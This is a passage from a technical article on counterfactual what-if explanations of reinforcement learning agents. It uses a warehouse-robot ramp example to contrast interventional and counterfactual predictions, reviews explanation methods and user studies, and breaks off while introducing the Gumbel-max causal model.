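# Counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents, and what-if trajectories that are not faithful to the original episode

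## Episodes, chance and the meaning of "what would have happened"

A counterfactual explanation of a reinforcement learning agent explains a decision by showing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. Besides games and robots, researchers have tried it on the treatment of HIV, epilepsy and sepsis. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) ask whether clinicians could have prevented a patient's death in hospital by acting differently.

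An answer can be a what-if trajectory, a simulated version of the recorded run with one or more actions changed. Several methods produce such trajectories, but a trajectory explains something only if it is a version of the run that took place. A simulator can just as easily produce a typical run that might have happened on another occasion, and the two look alike to the reader.

### Agents, policies and episodes

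At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one recorded run of states, actions and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The sum is an expected value because the same policy can produce many different episodes from the same starting state.

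The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Most of what follows uses one example, a warehouse robot that reaches a ramp and can drive up it fast or slowly. It slips with probability 0.10 if it drives fast and 0.02 if it drives slowly. These two probabilities are enough for planning, since driving fast is better if the time it saves is worth more than 0.08 times the harm done by a slip.

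Now suppose the robot drove fast and slipped, and the warehouse manager asks whether it would have slipped had it gone slowly. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that an MDP helps predict future states and design policies but is not sufficient for counterfactual predictions. Its probabilities describe how often the robot slips over many attempts at each speed, but not what would have happened in a particular attempt at the other speed.

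### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions at the lowest level, seeing, are about how observing x changes one's belief in y, written P(y | x). Questions at the second level, doing, are about what happens to y if somebody sets x, written P(y | do(x)). Questions at the top level, imagining, are about what y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred, written P(y_x | x′, y′). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same three levels and places ordinary supervised learning at the level of seeing and multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, at the level of doing.

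The ramp example shows how observing an action differs from setting it. If the robot's policy slows down only when the floor is wet, slow runs in the logs may have more slips than fast runs, even if slowing down makes slips less likely. To measure the effect of speed, an engineer has to set it regardless of the floor's condition and count the slips. Suppose the 0.10 and the 0.02 come from such a test. Then 2% is the interventional prediction for slow driving, which is what would happen on average under that action, with chance events drawn afresh.

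The manager's question belongs to the third level, and more tests of this kind cannot answer it. Pearl gives the example of a drug trial, where nobody can go back and see how the patients who took the drug would have fared without it. The engineer can put the robot back at the foot of the ramp and send it up slowly, but that is a new attempt under new conditions. Courts face the same difficulty, because they have only the one case to examine. Under the "but for" test, a defendant is responsible for an injury if, more likely than not, it would not have occurred but for what the defendant did.

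### The environment as a fixed function with noise

Answering the manager takes a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of unobserved noise. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write an MDP in this form with two equations for each time step:

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)  and  A_t = π(S_t)

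Here S is the state, A the action, π the policy and U_t the noise at step t. U_t contains all the environment's randomness, so once its value is fixed, the state and action determine the next state. The rewriting loses nothing, since the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that f(s, a, U_t) equals s′. Murphy's overview derives the MDP in this way and notes that this is standard in control theory.

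The rewriting makes it possible to hold the noise fixed while changing the action. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) calls the noise variables "scenarios", meaning everything about the environment that the agent cannot influence. In its example, Alice took a job at one company and later wonders about the offer she refused from another. Knowing how such jobs turn out on average doesn't help her. With a function f, she can compare f(first company, u) with f(second company, u), where u is the same in both and represents the working conditions the two companies really had.

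Let U be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that represents the conditions of an attempt on the ramp: the film of oil, the wear of the tyres and the balance of the load. Lower values mean worse conditions. A fast robot slips if U is at most 0.10 and a slow one if U is at most 0.02, which reproduces both slip rates. Oberst and Sontag give a threshold model of the same form.

### Infer the noise, change the action, recompute

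A counterfactual prediction then takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. The robot drove fast and slipped, so U was at most 0.10. Within that range every value is still equally likely.
2. Change the action. Replace "fast" with "slow" and leave everything else in the model alone.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise. The slow robot slips if U is at most 0.02, and given that U is at most 0.10, the probability of this is 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

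The interventional prediction skips the first step. It draws U afresh from the whole range between 0 and 1 and arrives at 2%.

Learning that a fast robot slipped makes it ten times as likely that a slow robot would have slipped too, because the slip is evidence of a bad ramp. Out of 1,000 fast attempts, about 100 end in a slip, and about 20 of those take place on a ramp so bad that a slow robot would also have slipped. In the other 900 attempts, the robot would not have slipped at either speed. Before the outcome is known, the chance that a slow robot would slip is therefore 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A slip rules out the 900 harmless attempts and raises the chance to 20 in 100, or 20%. The rarer slips are at high speed, the stronger this evidence is. If fast robots slipped half the time, learning of a slip would only double the chance, from 2% to 4%.

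The difference matters for blame. On the counterfactual answer, slowing down would have prevented this slip with probability 80%. An explanation built on the interventional answer would put it at 98% and make the choice of speed look worse than it was. The 80% is what Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of necessity, the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Under the assumptions of the ramp model, it equals the excess risk divided by the risk, (0.10 − 0.02)/0.10. Driving fast multiplies the risk by five, and Tian and Pearl add that courts have often treated a doubling of risk, which corresponds to a probability of necessity of one half, as the mark of legal responsibility.

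For a fast attempt that did not slip, the same three steps give a different result. U was above 0.10, so a slow robot would certainly not have slipped. Weighting the two kinds of episode by their frequency gives 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0% = 2%, which is the interventional figure. Buesing and colleagues prove that, in general, counterfactual predictions averaged over the episodes that the model generates equal the interventional prediction. Checking a what-if generator's average is therefore not enough to show that it is right about individual episodes. A generator that did not use the episode and always output 2% would be right on average but wrong about every attempt on the ramp, where the correct answer is either 20% or 0%.

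Inferring the noise sometimes changes the answer only slightly. After a slow climb without a slip, the probability that a fast climb would have slipped is 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%, compared with an interventional probability of 10%.

### What the 20% takes for granted

The threshold model contains an assumption that the slip rates do not supply, namely that whatever makes a slow robot slip would also make a fast one slip. The technical name is monotonicity. Epidemiologists say "no prevention", meaning that exposure to the risk never protects anybody. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, lists the four ways in which an outcome with two values can respond to a cause with two values, and on the ramp they come to this:

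| Type of attempt | Driving fast | Driving slowly | Share in the threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad at any speed | slips | slips | 2% |
| Bad only at high speed | slips | does not slip | 8% |
| Bad only at low speed | does not slip | slips | 0% |
| Harmless | does not slip | does not slip | 90% |

The assumption is that the third row is zero. This is plausible for a ramp, but momentum might carry a fast robot over a slick patch where a slow one would slip. Without the assumption, Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability of necessity between 80% and 100%, so the counterfactual chance of a slip is between 0% and 20%. Oberst and Sontag stress that such assumptions cannot be tested with data. They also found no equivalent of monotonicity in the literature for steps with more than two possible next states, and proposed the Gumbel-max model as the choice of f for that case.

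Researchers also disagree about whether the noise U stands for anything real. Tian and Pearl treat chance as ignorance, so U summarises unrecorded details that, together with the cause, determined the outcome. The statistician Philip Dawid denies that such details always exist, and holds that counterfactuals are meaningless where they do not. Beckers agrees with Dawid that the details do not always exist, but agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals are meaningful, and defines probabilities for them even where some of the chance is irreducible.

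The 20% figure for the ramp depends on treating chance as a fact about the ramp that was already there when the robot chose its speed. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, work out what follows if a model leaves out no hidden causes and the remaining variation is pure chance. The probability of necessity is then just the probability that the outcome fails to occur under the other action, here 98%. The counterfactual chance of a slip falls back to 2%, because the two attempts share no hidden condition that the slip could be evidence of. Treating chance as already fixed seems right for oil and worn tyres. It is less obviously right for every source of randomness in an environment, and if an environment has both kinds of noise, the answer can fall between 2% and 20%.

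### Two senses of "faithful"

A what-if trajectory is faithful to the episode if it keeps everything the changed action would not have altered, including chance events. Buesing and colleagues describe the aim of a counterfactual query as "keeping everything else the same", and Kazemi and colleagues distinguish a what-if that stays "tailored" to the observed path from one that has become an interventional prediction.

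The rest of the trajectory can differ from the original even when "everything else" is kept the same. If a forklift crossed the aisle at 10:02 in the original, it crosses at the same time in the what-if, but the robot, delayed by its slow climb, may now meet it.

More than one what-if trajectory can also be faithful to the same episode. Many noise values usually fit the same observed step, as every U up to 0.10 fits the slip, so the what-if outcome remains random, as Kazemi and colleagues note. A picture of the slow robot reaching the top safely is a fair draw from the counterfactual distribution, but shown alone it leaves out the one case in five in which the robot slips anyway. In an episode of many steps, each step has its own noise, so the inference has to be made at every step.

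Research on explainable AI more often uses "faithful" to describe how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that a judge might trust a plausible but unfaithful account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend. They also argue that faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies.

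A common test of an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent, described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove the features or time steps that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. Robots that write out their reasoning before they act allow a more direct check. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) counts such reasoning as mechanistically faithful only if it helps cause the action. If the reasoning is faithful, replacing a written decision to keep to the lane with one to turn right should change what the vehicle does.

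An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy sets the speed from the battery level alone. The explanation that the robot drove fast because its battery was more than half full is faithful to the policy, but the manager can't learn from it whether a slow climb would have ended in a slip. The manager can get that answer from the 20% figure, which would be just as correct if the policy had chosen the speed for a different reason.

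## How what-if trajectories are made and used to explain a decision

To tell the warehouse manager whether a slow climb would have ended better, an explanation method has to simulate one. In practice, this means running a simulator from some point in the episode with a different action. This requires choosing where the what-if trajectory departs from the episode, which action replaces the one taken, who acts afterwards, where the chance events come from, how many steps to simulate and what to compare at the end. Published methods differ on all of these choices. The source of the chance events determines whether the result is faithful to the episode, but several papers don't specify it.

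### Departure, alternative and continuation

One early method takes the alternative from the user's question. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, use an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why it moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the second half of the question into a policy. The trained agent already has an action value Q_t(s, a) for each state and action, which is the sum of future rewards it can expect from taking a in s and then following its policy. The method adds a bonus Q_I for the actions the user proposed:

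Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The alternative policy chooses actions using Q_f. The bonus shrinks as the simulated state moves away from the state the user asked about, so the simulated agent follows the suggestion for a while and then returns to its learned behaviour. The program simulates both policies, describes the states in terms such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", and lists the outcomes that occur on only one path.

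*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a program that makes what-if trajectories without needing a question from the user. At each state of a run, COViz reloads the simulator, forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets the policy continue, for seven steps in all. The agent drives a car on a simulated motorway. In the video, a red rectangle starts around the car and moves away from it as the original and what-if trajectories diverge. COViz chooses which states to show by comparing the agent's estimates of how good the final states of the two trajectories are.

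In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) apply a similar procedure to a whole run. They rank recorded runs by an importance score and select the one with the best outcome from those ranked highest. At every state in that run, they forbid the original action, make the agent take another, and then let the policy choose the actions that follow. They compare these alternatives with the selected run on total reward and number of steps. In two standard control tasks, Acrobot and LunarLander, the alternatives generally did worse, and they offer this result as an answer to "Why this, and not that?"

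If the agent regains control after one step, it may undo the change. When Amitai and colleagues picked the states in which the agent's action values differed most, the cars steered straight back to their original course and the two videos were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, do this by holding the alternative action over an interval. Their system uses language models to turn a typed question into a simulation, and it also accepts vaguer requests. If an operator asks what more conservative control would have done, the program replaces the original actions a_t with

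a′_t = a′_{t−1} + α(a_t − a′_{t−1})

where α lies between 0 and 1, so the new actions follow the old ones sluggishly. For "aggressive" control, α is above 1. An operator can also ask about a different controller altogether, such as one that only switches between two settings, and a language model then writes the code for it. The test case was a system of four connected water tanks in which the agent sets the voltage of two pumps, and the comparison covers water levels and rewards. The system matched 96.7% of questions to the right explanation tool. That figure is about the handling of questions and leaves open whether the simulated answers are correct.

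*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) does not use the agent's policy to choose actions in the what-if trajectory. It searches for a list of actions that would have prevented a failure, such as a crash, with few changes made late in the episode. The list replaces the last five actions on a simulated motorway or the last ten in a farming simulation. The trajectory shows what those actions would have led to, rather than how the agent would have coped if it had regained control after a single deviation.

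The length of the simulation is also a compromise. Amitai and colleagues found that too few steps leave no time for a difference to appear, while more steps bring in the influence of later states. If the simulator samples new random outcomes rather than reusing those from the original episode, each added step can also introduce differences that the changed action did not cause.

### Where the chance events come from

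Of these methods, ACTER accounts for chance most explicitly. Gajcin and Dusparic group the random events in an episode, such as the weather or other drivers' behaviour, into a "stochastic configuration". A candidate list of actions is valid if it avoids the failure under the original episode's configuration. Its certainty is the share of simulated configurations in which it avoids the failure. In their illustration, a plant dies in sunny weather and the program tries giving it more water at the first step. This change is valid if the plant would have survived the same sunny days, and its certainty is how often the plant survives across simulated weather conditions.

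In the motorway test, the program found a valid list for 89% of 247 crashes. All of these lists avoid the crash in the original episode by construction, but their average certainty was 0.85. In the farming test, the paper reports an average certainty of 0.0, although every list saved the plant in its own weather. Taken at face value, this means the advice would never save a plant in different weather. The figure may be a mistake, since the paper also reports that harvesting earlier often prevented the failure, which should work in more than one kind of weather.

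ACTER can replay the weather because it has access to the simulator that produced it. To replay an episode recorded in a real field or warehouse, somebody would first have to infer the chance events.

Van der Waa and colleagues get a single path from a random environment by taking the most probable next state at every step, rather than keeping the original chance events or drawing new ones. On the ramp, the most probable result of driving fast is that the robot does not slip, so the explanation would leave out the slip the manager is asking about. Even if the robot drives up the ramp fast 50 times, the path built from the most probable steps contains no slip, although the probability of at least one slip is over 99% if the climbs are independent. Van der Waa and colleagues mention a model of all the possible paths as an alternative.

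For COViz and the rollouts of Clifford and colleagues, whether the what-if has the same chance events as the original depends on how the software reloads a state, which neither paper specifies. A simulator usually takes its chance events from a random number generator, a formula that produces a fixed series of numbers from a given starting point. If reloading a state also restores the generator, the what-if gets the same numbers as the original. Otherwise it gets new ones. Even the same numbers may be assigned to different events, for instance if the changed action brings another car into view and that car takes the number that went to the next car in the original.

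Chance matters less when the object of the explanation is a reward function. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, study reward functions that a program has learned from human behaviour or feedback and that may not match what people want. They show a stretch of a run next to an alternative that starts in the same state, together with the average reward that the function gives to each. A car that drives straight might get +4 and one that swerves +2, which suggests that the function penalises swerving. They select the pairs by six quality criteria:

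- **Validity:** the two average rewards differ widely.
- **Proximity:** the states and actions in the two stretches are similar.
- **Diversity:** the pair differs from pairs already shown.
- **State importance:** the alternative starts where the policy strongly favours some actions over others.
- **Realisticness:** a policy trained on this reward function would be likely to produce the alternative, which they measure by how much its reward exceeds the original's.
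- **Sparsity:** both stretches are short.

One of their algorithms searches a tree of possible actions for the pair with the best weighted score. A simpler one deviates from the original for three steps and then follows the policy. Both run the simulator forward without inferring anything about the original's chance events, and none of the six criteria rewards keeping those events the same. Proximity is the closest to doing so, but a faithful what-if can look very different from the episode, as in the forklift example.

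A reward function gives a trajectory the same reward whether or not it could have happened in the original episode, so pairs of original and what-if trajectories are still informative about the function. Wehner and colleagues also write that the difference in rewards "can be causally explained by the difference in actions", but this is true only if both trajectories have the same chance events or the environment has none. Otherwise, chance may account for some of the difference.

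| Method | What changes | Chance events in the what-if | What the user compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | The policy, as the user's question suggests | Most probable outcome at each step | Events on each path |
| Amitai and colleagues | One action, to the second-best | Unspecified; fresh unless reloading restores the generator | Videos of the two futures |
| Wehner and colleagues | Several actions | Simulated forward, with no inference from the episode | Average learned rewards |
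| Gajcin and Dusparic (ACTER) | Up to five or ten actions before a failure | Kept to test validity, redrawn to test certainty | Failure or no failure, and the risk of it |
| Kim and colleagues | Actions over an interval, the style of control or the controller | Simulated forward, with no inference from the episode | Water levels and rewards |
| Clifford and colleagues | One action at each state in turn | Unspecified; fresh unless reloading restores the generator | Total reward and length |

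### Counterfactuals that alter the state

Much of the literature uses "counterfactual explanation" in another sense. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, defines it as an explanation that identifies which part of the input must change for the model's output to change. In reinforcement learning, the input is the state and the output is the agent's action. If the robot sets its speed by battery level, one such explanation is that it would have driven slowly if its battery had been below half. This kind of explanation shows how the policy's choice of action depends on the state, while a what-if trajectory shows what would happen in the environment after a different action. Because it does not predict the rest of the episode, it cannot be unfaithful to the episode, although it can be unfaithful to the policy.

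This usage comes from supervised learning, where the standard example is telling a rejected loan applicant what change to the application would have secured the loan. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) argue that the definition does not carry over directly, because an agent takes a sequence of actions and has goals and plans. One difficulty is that two states can look almost the same but be many actions apart.

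RACCER (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) looks for an altered state that the agent can reach from the present one. It favors short sequences of actions that the policy is likely to take and that reliably end in a state where the agent chooses the action in question. To measure reliability, it runs each sequence ten times with new random draws. New draws are appropriate because the explanation is about the future. For example, a loan applicant would be told "if you increase your income, you will be approved" rather than "had your income been higher, you would have been approved".

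Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, include a variant called Rewind that changes the agent's past actions instead, and test it on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. Rewind took about 71 seconds per explanation, compared with 35 for the forward-looking version. It searches for what needed to be different in the past, but keeps RACCER's objectives, including success under varying chance events. A past that scores well would therefore usually have led to another decision, but might not have done so in the episode being explained.

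*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer altered states. A user who asks why the agent did not take an action usually has the result of that action in mind already, so simulating it forward adds little. Their system trains a second model that predicts backwards, from a later state to the one before it, and uses it to generate the scene in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. This may help a user who cannot retrain a robot but can move the object that confuses it.

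Frost, Watkins and colleagues use the phrase "counterfactual trajectories" in another sense in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They guide an agent into unfamiliar states to show how it copes with new conditions. The resulting trajectories are not versions of a particular episode.

### Explaining a choice and explaining an outcome

A policy picks an action before the agent can know how chance events will turn out. The robot chose its speed before it slipped, so the slip cannot have been a reason for the choice. This suggests that "why did it drive fast?" and "would this climb have ended better at low speed?" need different comparisons. Explaining the choice requires comparing the interventional predictions for each speed, which describe the robot's prospects when it chose. Whether this climb would have ended better depends on the conditions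 the robot actually met, so answering that question requires the counterfactual prediction.

Suppose a slip costs 100 and a slow climb costs 10 in lost time. After a fast climb that ended in a slip, there are three ways to compare the speeds:

| Comparison | Cost of driving fast | Cost of driving slowly | Better speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance drawn afresh for both | 10 | 12 | Fast, by 2 |
| The episode's chance events kept for both | 100 | 30 | Slow, by 70 |
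| The recorded climb against a fresh slow climb | 100 | 12 | Slow, by 88 |

The probability of slipping is 10% at high speed and 2% at low speed with fresh chance events, but 100% at high speed and 20% at low speed with the episode's own chance events. Driving slowly adds a penalty of 10 in both cases.

The first two rows are both correct, but confusing them would mislead the manager. If the manager takes the 70 as an evaluation of the policy, they will make the robot drive slowly and lose 2 per climb on average. If they take the first row as a statement about this climb, they will conclude that driving slowly would have been slightly worse, when it would probably have prevented the slip. The two results are consistent because slow driving would have been better by 70 in the 10% of fast climbs that end in a slip and worse by 10 in the other 90%, which averages to a loss of 2.

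The last row can't be used to answer either question, because it compares an outcome that has already happened with an average over outcomes that have not. A method makes this error whenever it compares a recorded run with alternatives that have fresh chance events. The error grows if the recorded run was selected for its good result, as in the procedure of Clifford and colleagues. On the ramp, the best fast climbs are those without a slip, and they have no penalty. A fresh slow climb has an average penalty of 12, so driving fast seems better by 12. Its real advantage is 2, and the other 10 comes from selecting lucky climbs. Repeating the original action with fresh chance events would expose the error, since the fast climb would then have an average penalty of 10. The error is small in an environment with little randomness.

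The argument is weaker for choices than for outcomes. An interventional comparison can show that a choice was good without showing what produced it. If the robot sets its speed from the battery level alone, the slip rates played no part in its decision, even if they justify it well. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* describes agents built so that an explanation can show what produced the choice. Such an agent computes its action values from its predictions about features of the future, and the explanation contrasts those predictions for the two actions. If the predictions are wrong, the explanation repeats their errors about the world but still accurately describes how the agent chose.

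Some chance events happen before the agent makes its choice. In the ramp model, the oil was on the floor before the robot chose its speed. The prediction that explains a choice should keep what the agent had already observed and redraw only what was still unknown to it. For example, if the robot had slipped on the same ramp an hour earlier and its state included that slip, the prediction should take the slip into account.

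People who ask why an agent did something do not always say which comparison they want. Miller's survey of over 250 papers on how people explain things to each other found that they ask "why P rather than Q?" when an event surprises them, often leaving Q unsaid. A manager who asks why the robot drove fast is probably asking because it slipped, and may want to know about both the policy and the accident. An explanation can cover both: driving fast costs less on average, but this time a slow climb would have had an 80% chance of avoiding the slip.

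### What people learn from what-ifs

Most user studies test whether people understand the agent, which is closer to explaining choices than outcomes. Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents with different preferences for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four situations per agent and judged which of two preferences was stronger. In the first study, with 115 people after exclusions, each person saw one type of explanation. On average, participants answered 31% of questions correctly with plain video summaries, 42% with COViz, 45% with bar charts that split the agent's expected reward into its components, and 64% with COViz and the charts together. In the second study, 49 people used COViz, the charts and the combination, and scored 40%, 48% and 63% respectively. More than half ranked COViz first, and more than half ranked the combination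 last, although they did best with it. The combination was always shown last in that study, so practice may have helped, but the first study does not have this problem.

What-ifs therefore seem to help when added to a statement of the agent's expected rewards, but on their own they did no better than the charts. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested the related assumption that people do better when a policy is explained by how it differs from one they already know. Complete descriptions of the policy were generally more effective than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no less effective when they were longer.

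Results for altered states are mixed. Singh and colleagues showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot that failed to make coffee because something in its world had changed. Participants picked the cause from 16 combinations of object and event. The 37 who also saw pictures of what the robot had expected were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the other 33. The study does not show that altered states work better than forward what-ifs, because the control group saw no explanation and the researchers had trained the robot to be brittle.

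Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with an earlier method that generates altered states without considering how the agent could reach them. Of 153 recruits, 121 passed the attention checks. Participants who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for those who saw the earlier method's. When asked to choose the agent that better suited a stated preference, the RACCER group was right 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, but this difference was not significant. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a more practical task, in which non-experts had to tell which of two agents playing Space Invaders was flawed. Frost and colleagues report that, on one of two tasks, their trajectories helped users check agents better than baseline methods did.

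Whether people like an explanation is a poor sign of whether they learned from it. Van der Waa and colleagues asked 82 people only which explanations they preferred, and most favoured those that covered the whole policy and gave a lot of information. Gajcin's *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tested semifactuals, which show a different scenario with the same outcome. Users rated them highly, but the study found no significant effect on their understanding of the agent.

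The ACTER study comes closest to testing whether what-ifs mislead. Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 people examples of crashes. One group saw which earlier action to change and what to do instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then diagnosed new crashes without help. They did about equally well, finding the right action 42.59% and 42.22% of the time and the right correction 17.03% and 18.5% of the time. But the group that had seen full what-ifs was significantly more confident that it understood the agent, which Gajcin and Dusparic call worrying. The what-ifs were accurate for the episodes they came from, so the study shows that even correct explanations can leave people with misplaced confidence.

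Outside reinforcement learning, the evidence on trust is also mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by how often people relied on an AI system. Only counterfactual explanations that gave intervals instead of single values raised reliance significantly compared with a control group, and the effect disappeared when participants could not see key features.

None of these studies gave people what-ifs known to be inaccurate and measured whether they were misled, and no other published study appears to have done so. A direct test would show two groups the same failed episode. One group would also see a what-if that keeps the episode's chance events, and the other would see one that redraws them. Both groups would then estimate how likely the alternative action was to have prevented the failure. The existing results cannot replace this test, because a typical run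 may be just as useful as a faithful one for working out whether a car prefers speed or the right-hand lane.

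## Inferring the chance events of the original episode

The ramp's chance events were easy to infer because a climb has only two outcomes and the threshold model gives f, the function that turns noise into outcomes. In most environments, a step can lead to more than two next states, and nobody knows f.

Before the Gumbel-max model was introduced, Buesing and colleagues tested this kind of inference in an environment where f is known. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets on a 10 × 10 grid. Moves have no random effects, but at every step each tile appears empty with probability 0.9, so the main thing to infer is the level's layout. They trained models to reconstruct the layout from 0 to 50 steps of a recorded episode, then ran a different policy on the reconstructed level. The more steps a model had, the more accurately these runs predicted the policy's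 performance. With no steps, the model had to make up levels, which were often unsolvable.

The models had access to the true layouts during training, which a real log would not provide. Buesing and colleagues also warn that poor inference could attribute an outcome to the agent's actions when the environment caused it, which would make other actions look better than they were.

### One crate and four bays

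Once the steps themselves are random, somebody has to choose f, and the MDP does not settle the choice. Oberst and Sontag show this with a step that has four possible outcomes. To make it concrete, suppose a robot pushes a crate, which slides into one of four bays with these probabilities:

| | Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Bay 3 | Bay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard push, p | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gentle push, p′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
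| Ratio p′/p | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

The robot pushed hard and the crate ended up in bay 2. Where would it have gone after a gentle push?

One way to build f is to extend the threshold model. U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into one interval per bay, each as long as the bay's probability. The crate goes to the bay whose interval contains U. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, a hard push sends the crate to bay 2 when U is between 0.25 and 0.50. For a gentle push, bay 1 has no interval, bay 2 has 0 to 0.25 and bay 3 has 0.25 to 0.50. Every value of U that fits the log therefore sends the gently pushed crate to bay 3.

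But nothing in the MDP says that the intervals have to lie in that order, and other orders lead to other answers:

| Order of the intervals | Values of U that fit the log | Bay after a gentle push |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 3, with certainty |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 4, with certainty |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0 to 0.25 | 2, with certainty |

Oberst and Sontag give the first two orders, and the third is just as easy to construct. All three reproduce both rows of probabilities exactly, so pushing more crates, hard or gently, would give an engineer no evidence for one order over another.

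The MDP leaves much of the causal model undetermined. For this step, the noise matters only in determining which bay follows a hard push and which follows a gentle one. That makes 16 possible pairs of bays, and a causal model assigns a probability to each pair. The MDP gives only the overall probability of each bay after a hard push and after a gentle one, which puts seven independent constraints on the 16 probabilities. In a whole MDP, the noise has to specify a next state for every combination of state and action. Lally and colleagues note that the number of possible specifications is the number of states raised to the power of the number of states times the number of actions, which is 10^20 for ten states and two actions.

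Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, describe the missing information as the dependence between outcomes under different actions. At one extreme, the noise behind the hard push is independent of the noise behind the gentle one. The log then doesn't help to infer what the gentle push would have done, and the counterfactual probabilities are those in the gentle row of the table. Any other answer requires an assumption about how the two are related.

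### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag find the answer "bay 3" unintuitive. A gentle push makes bay 3 less likely than a hard push does and leaves the probability of bay 2 unchanged, so why would the crate move from bay 2 to bay 3? They propose an assumption that excludes such cases. Let p_i and p′_i be the probabilities of outcome i under the action taken and under the alternative. A causal model satisfies counterfactual stability if, for an episode in which outcome i occurred and for every other outcome j,

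p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j  implies  P(outcome j under the alternative | outcome i occurred) = 0.

The outcome can switch from i to j only if the change of action multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. This factor is 1 for bay 2 and 0.83 for bay 3, so the crate cannot switch to bay 3. It cannot switch to bay 1 either, but it could switch to bay 4, where the factor is 2.5.

If the observed outcome has the highest ratio, or ties for it, stability guarantees the same outcome in the what-if. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. Their probabilities add up to one, so if one becomes more likely, the other becomes less likely, and the outcome can only switch to the one that became more likely.

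With more than two outcomes, stability narrows the answer but may not determine it. For these two pushes, both the order 1, 2, 4, 3 and the order 2, 1, 3, 4 satisfy the assumption. The crate would certainly have left bay 2 under one order and certainly have stayed there under the other, and a mixture of the two can give any probability in between. Stability rules out bay 3 but does not determine how the probability is divided between bays 2 and 4.

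The assumption can also permit what-ifs that an expert would reject. Haugh and Singal give the example of a treatment with three possible results:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| With treatment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An untreated patient had the "better" result, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anybody worse. Stability still allows a what-if in which treatment harms this patient, because the ratio for "bad" (1) is higher than the ratio for "better" (0.67). The definition of stability does not use the order of the results from bad to best. Haugh and Singal conclude that the use of stability needs support from domain knowledge, and they show how to add the doctors' knowledge as a separate constraint.

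### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, Oberst and Sontag picked one model that satisfies stability. It gives every possible next state s its own independent noise term G_s, and the next state is the one with the largest sum of log-probability and noise:

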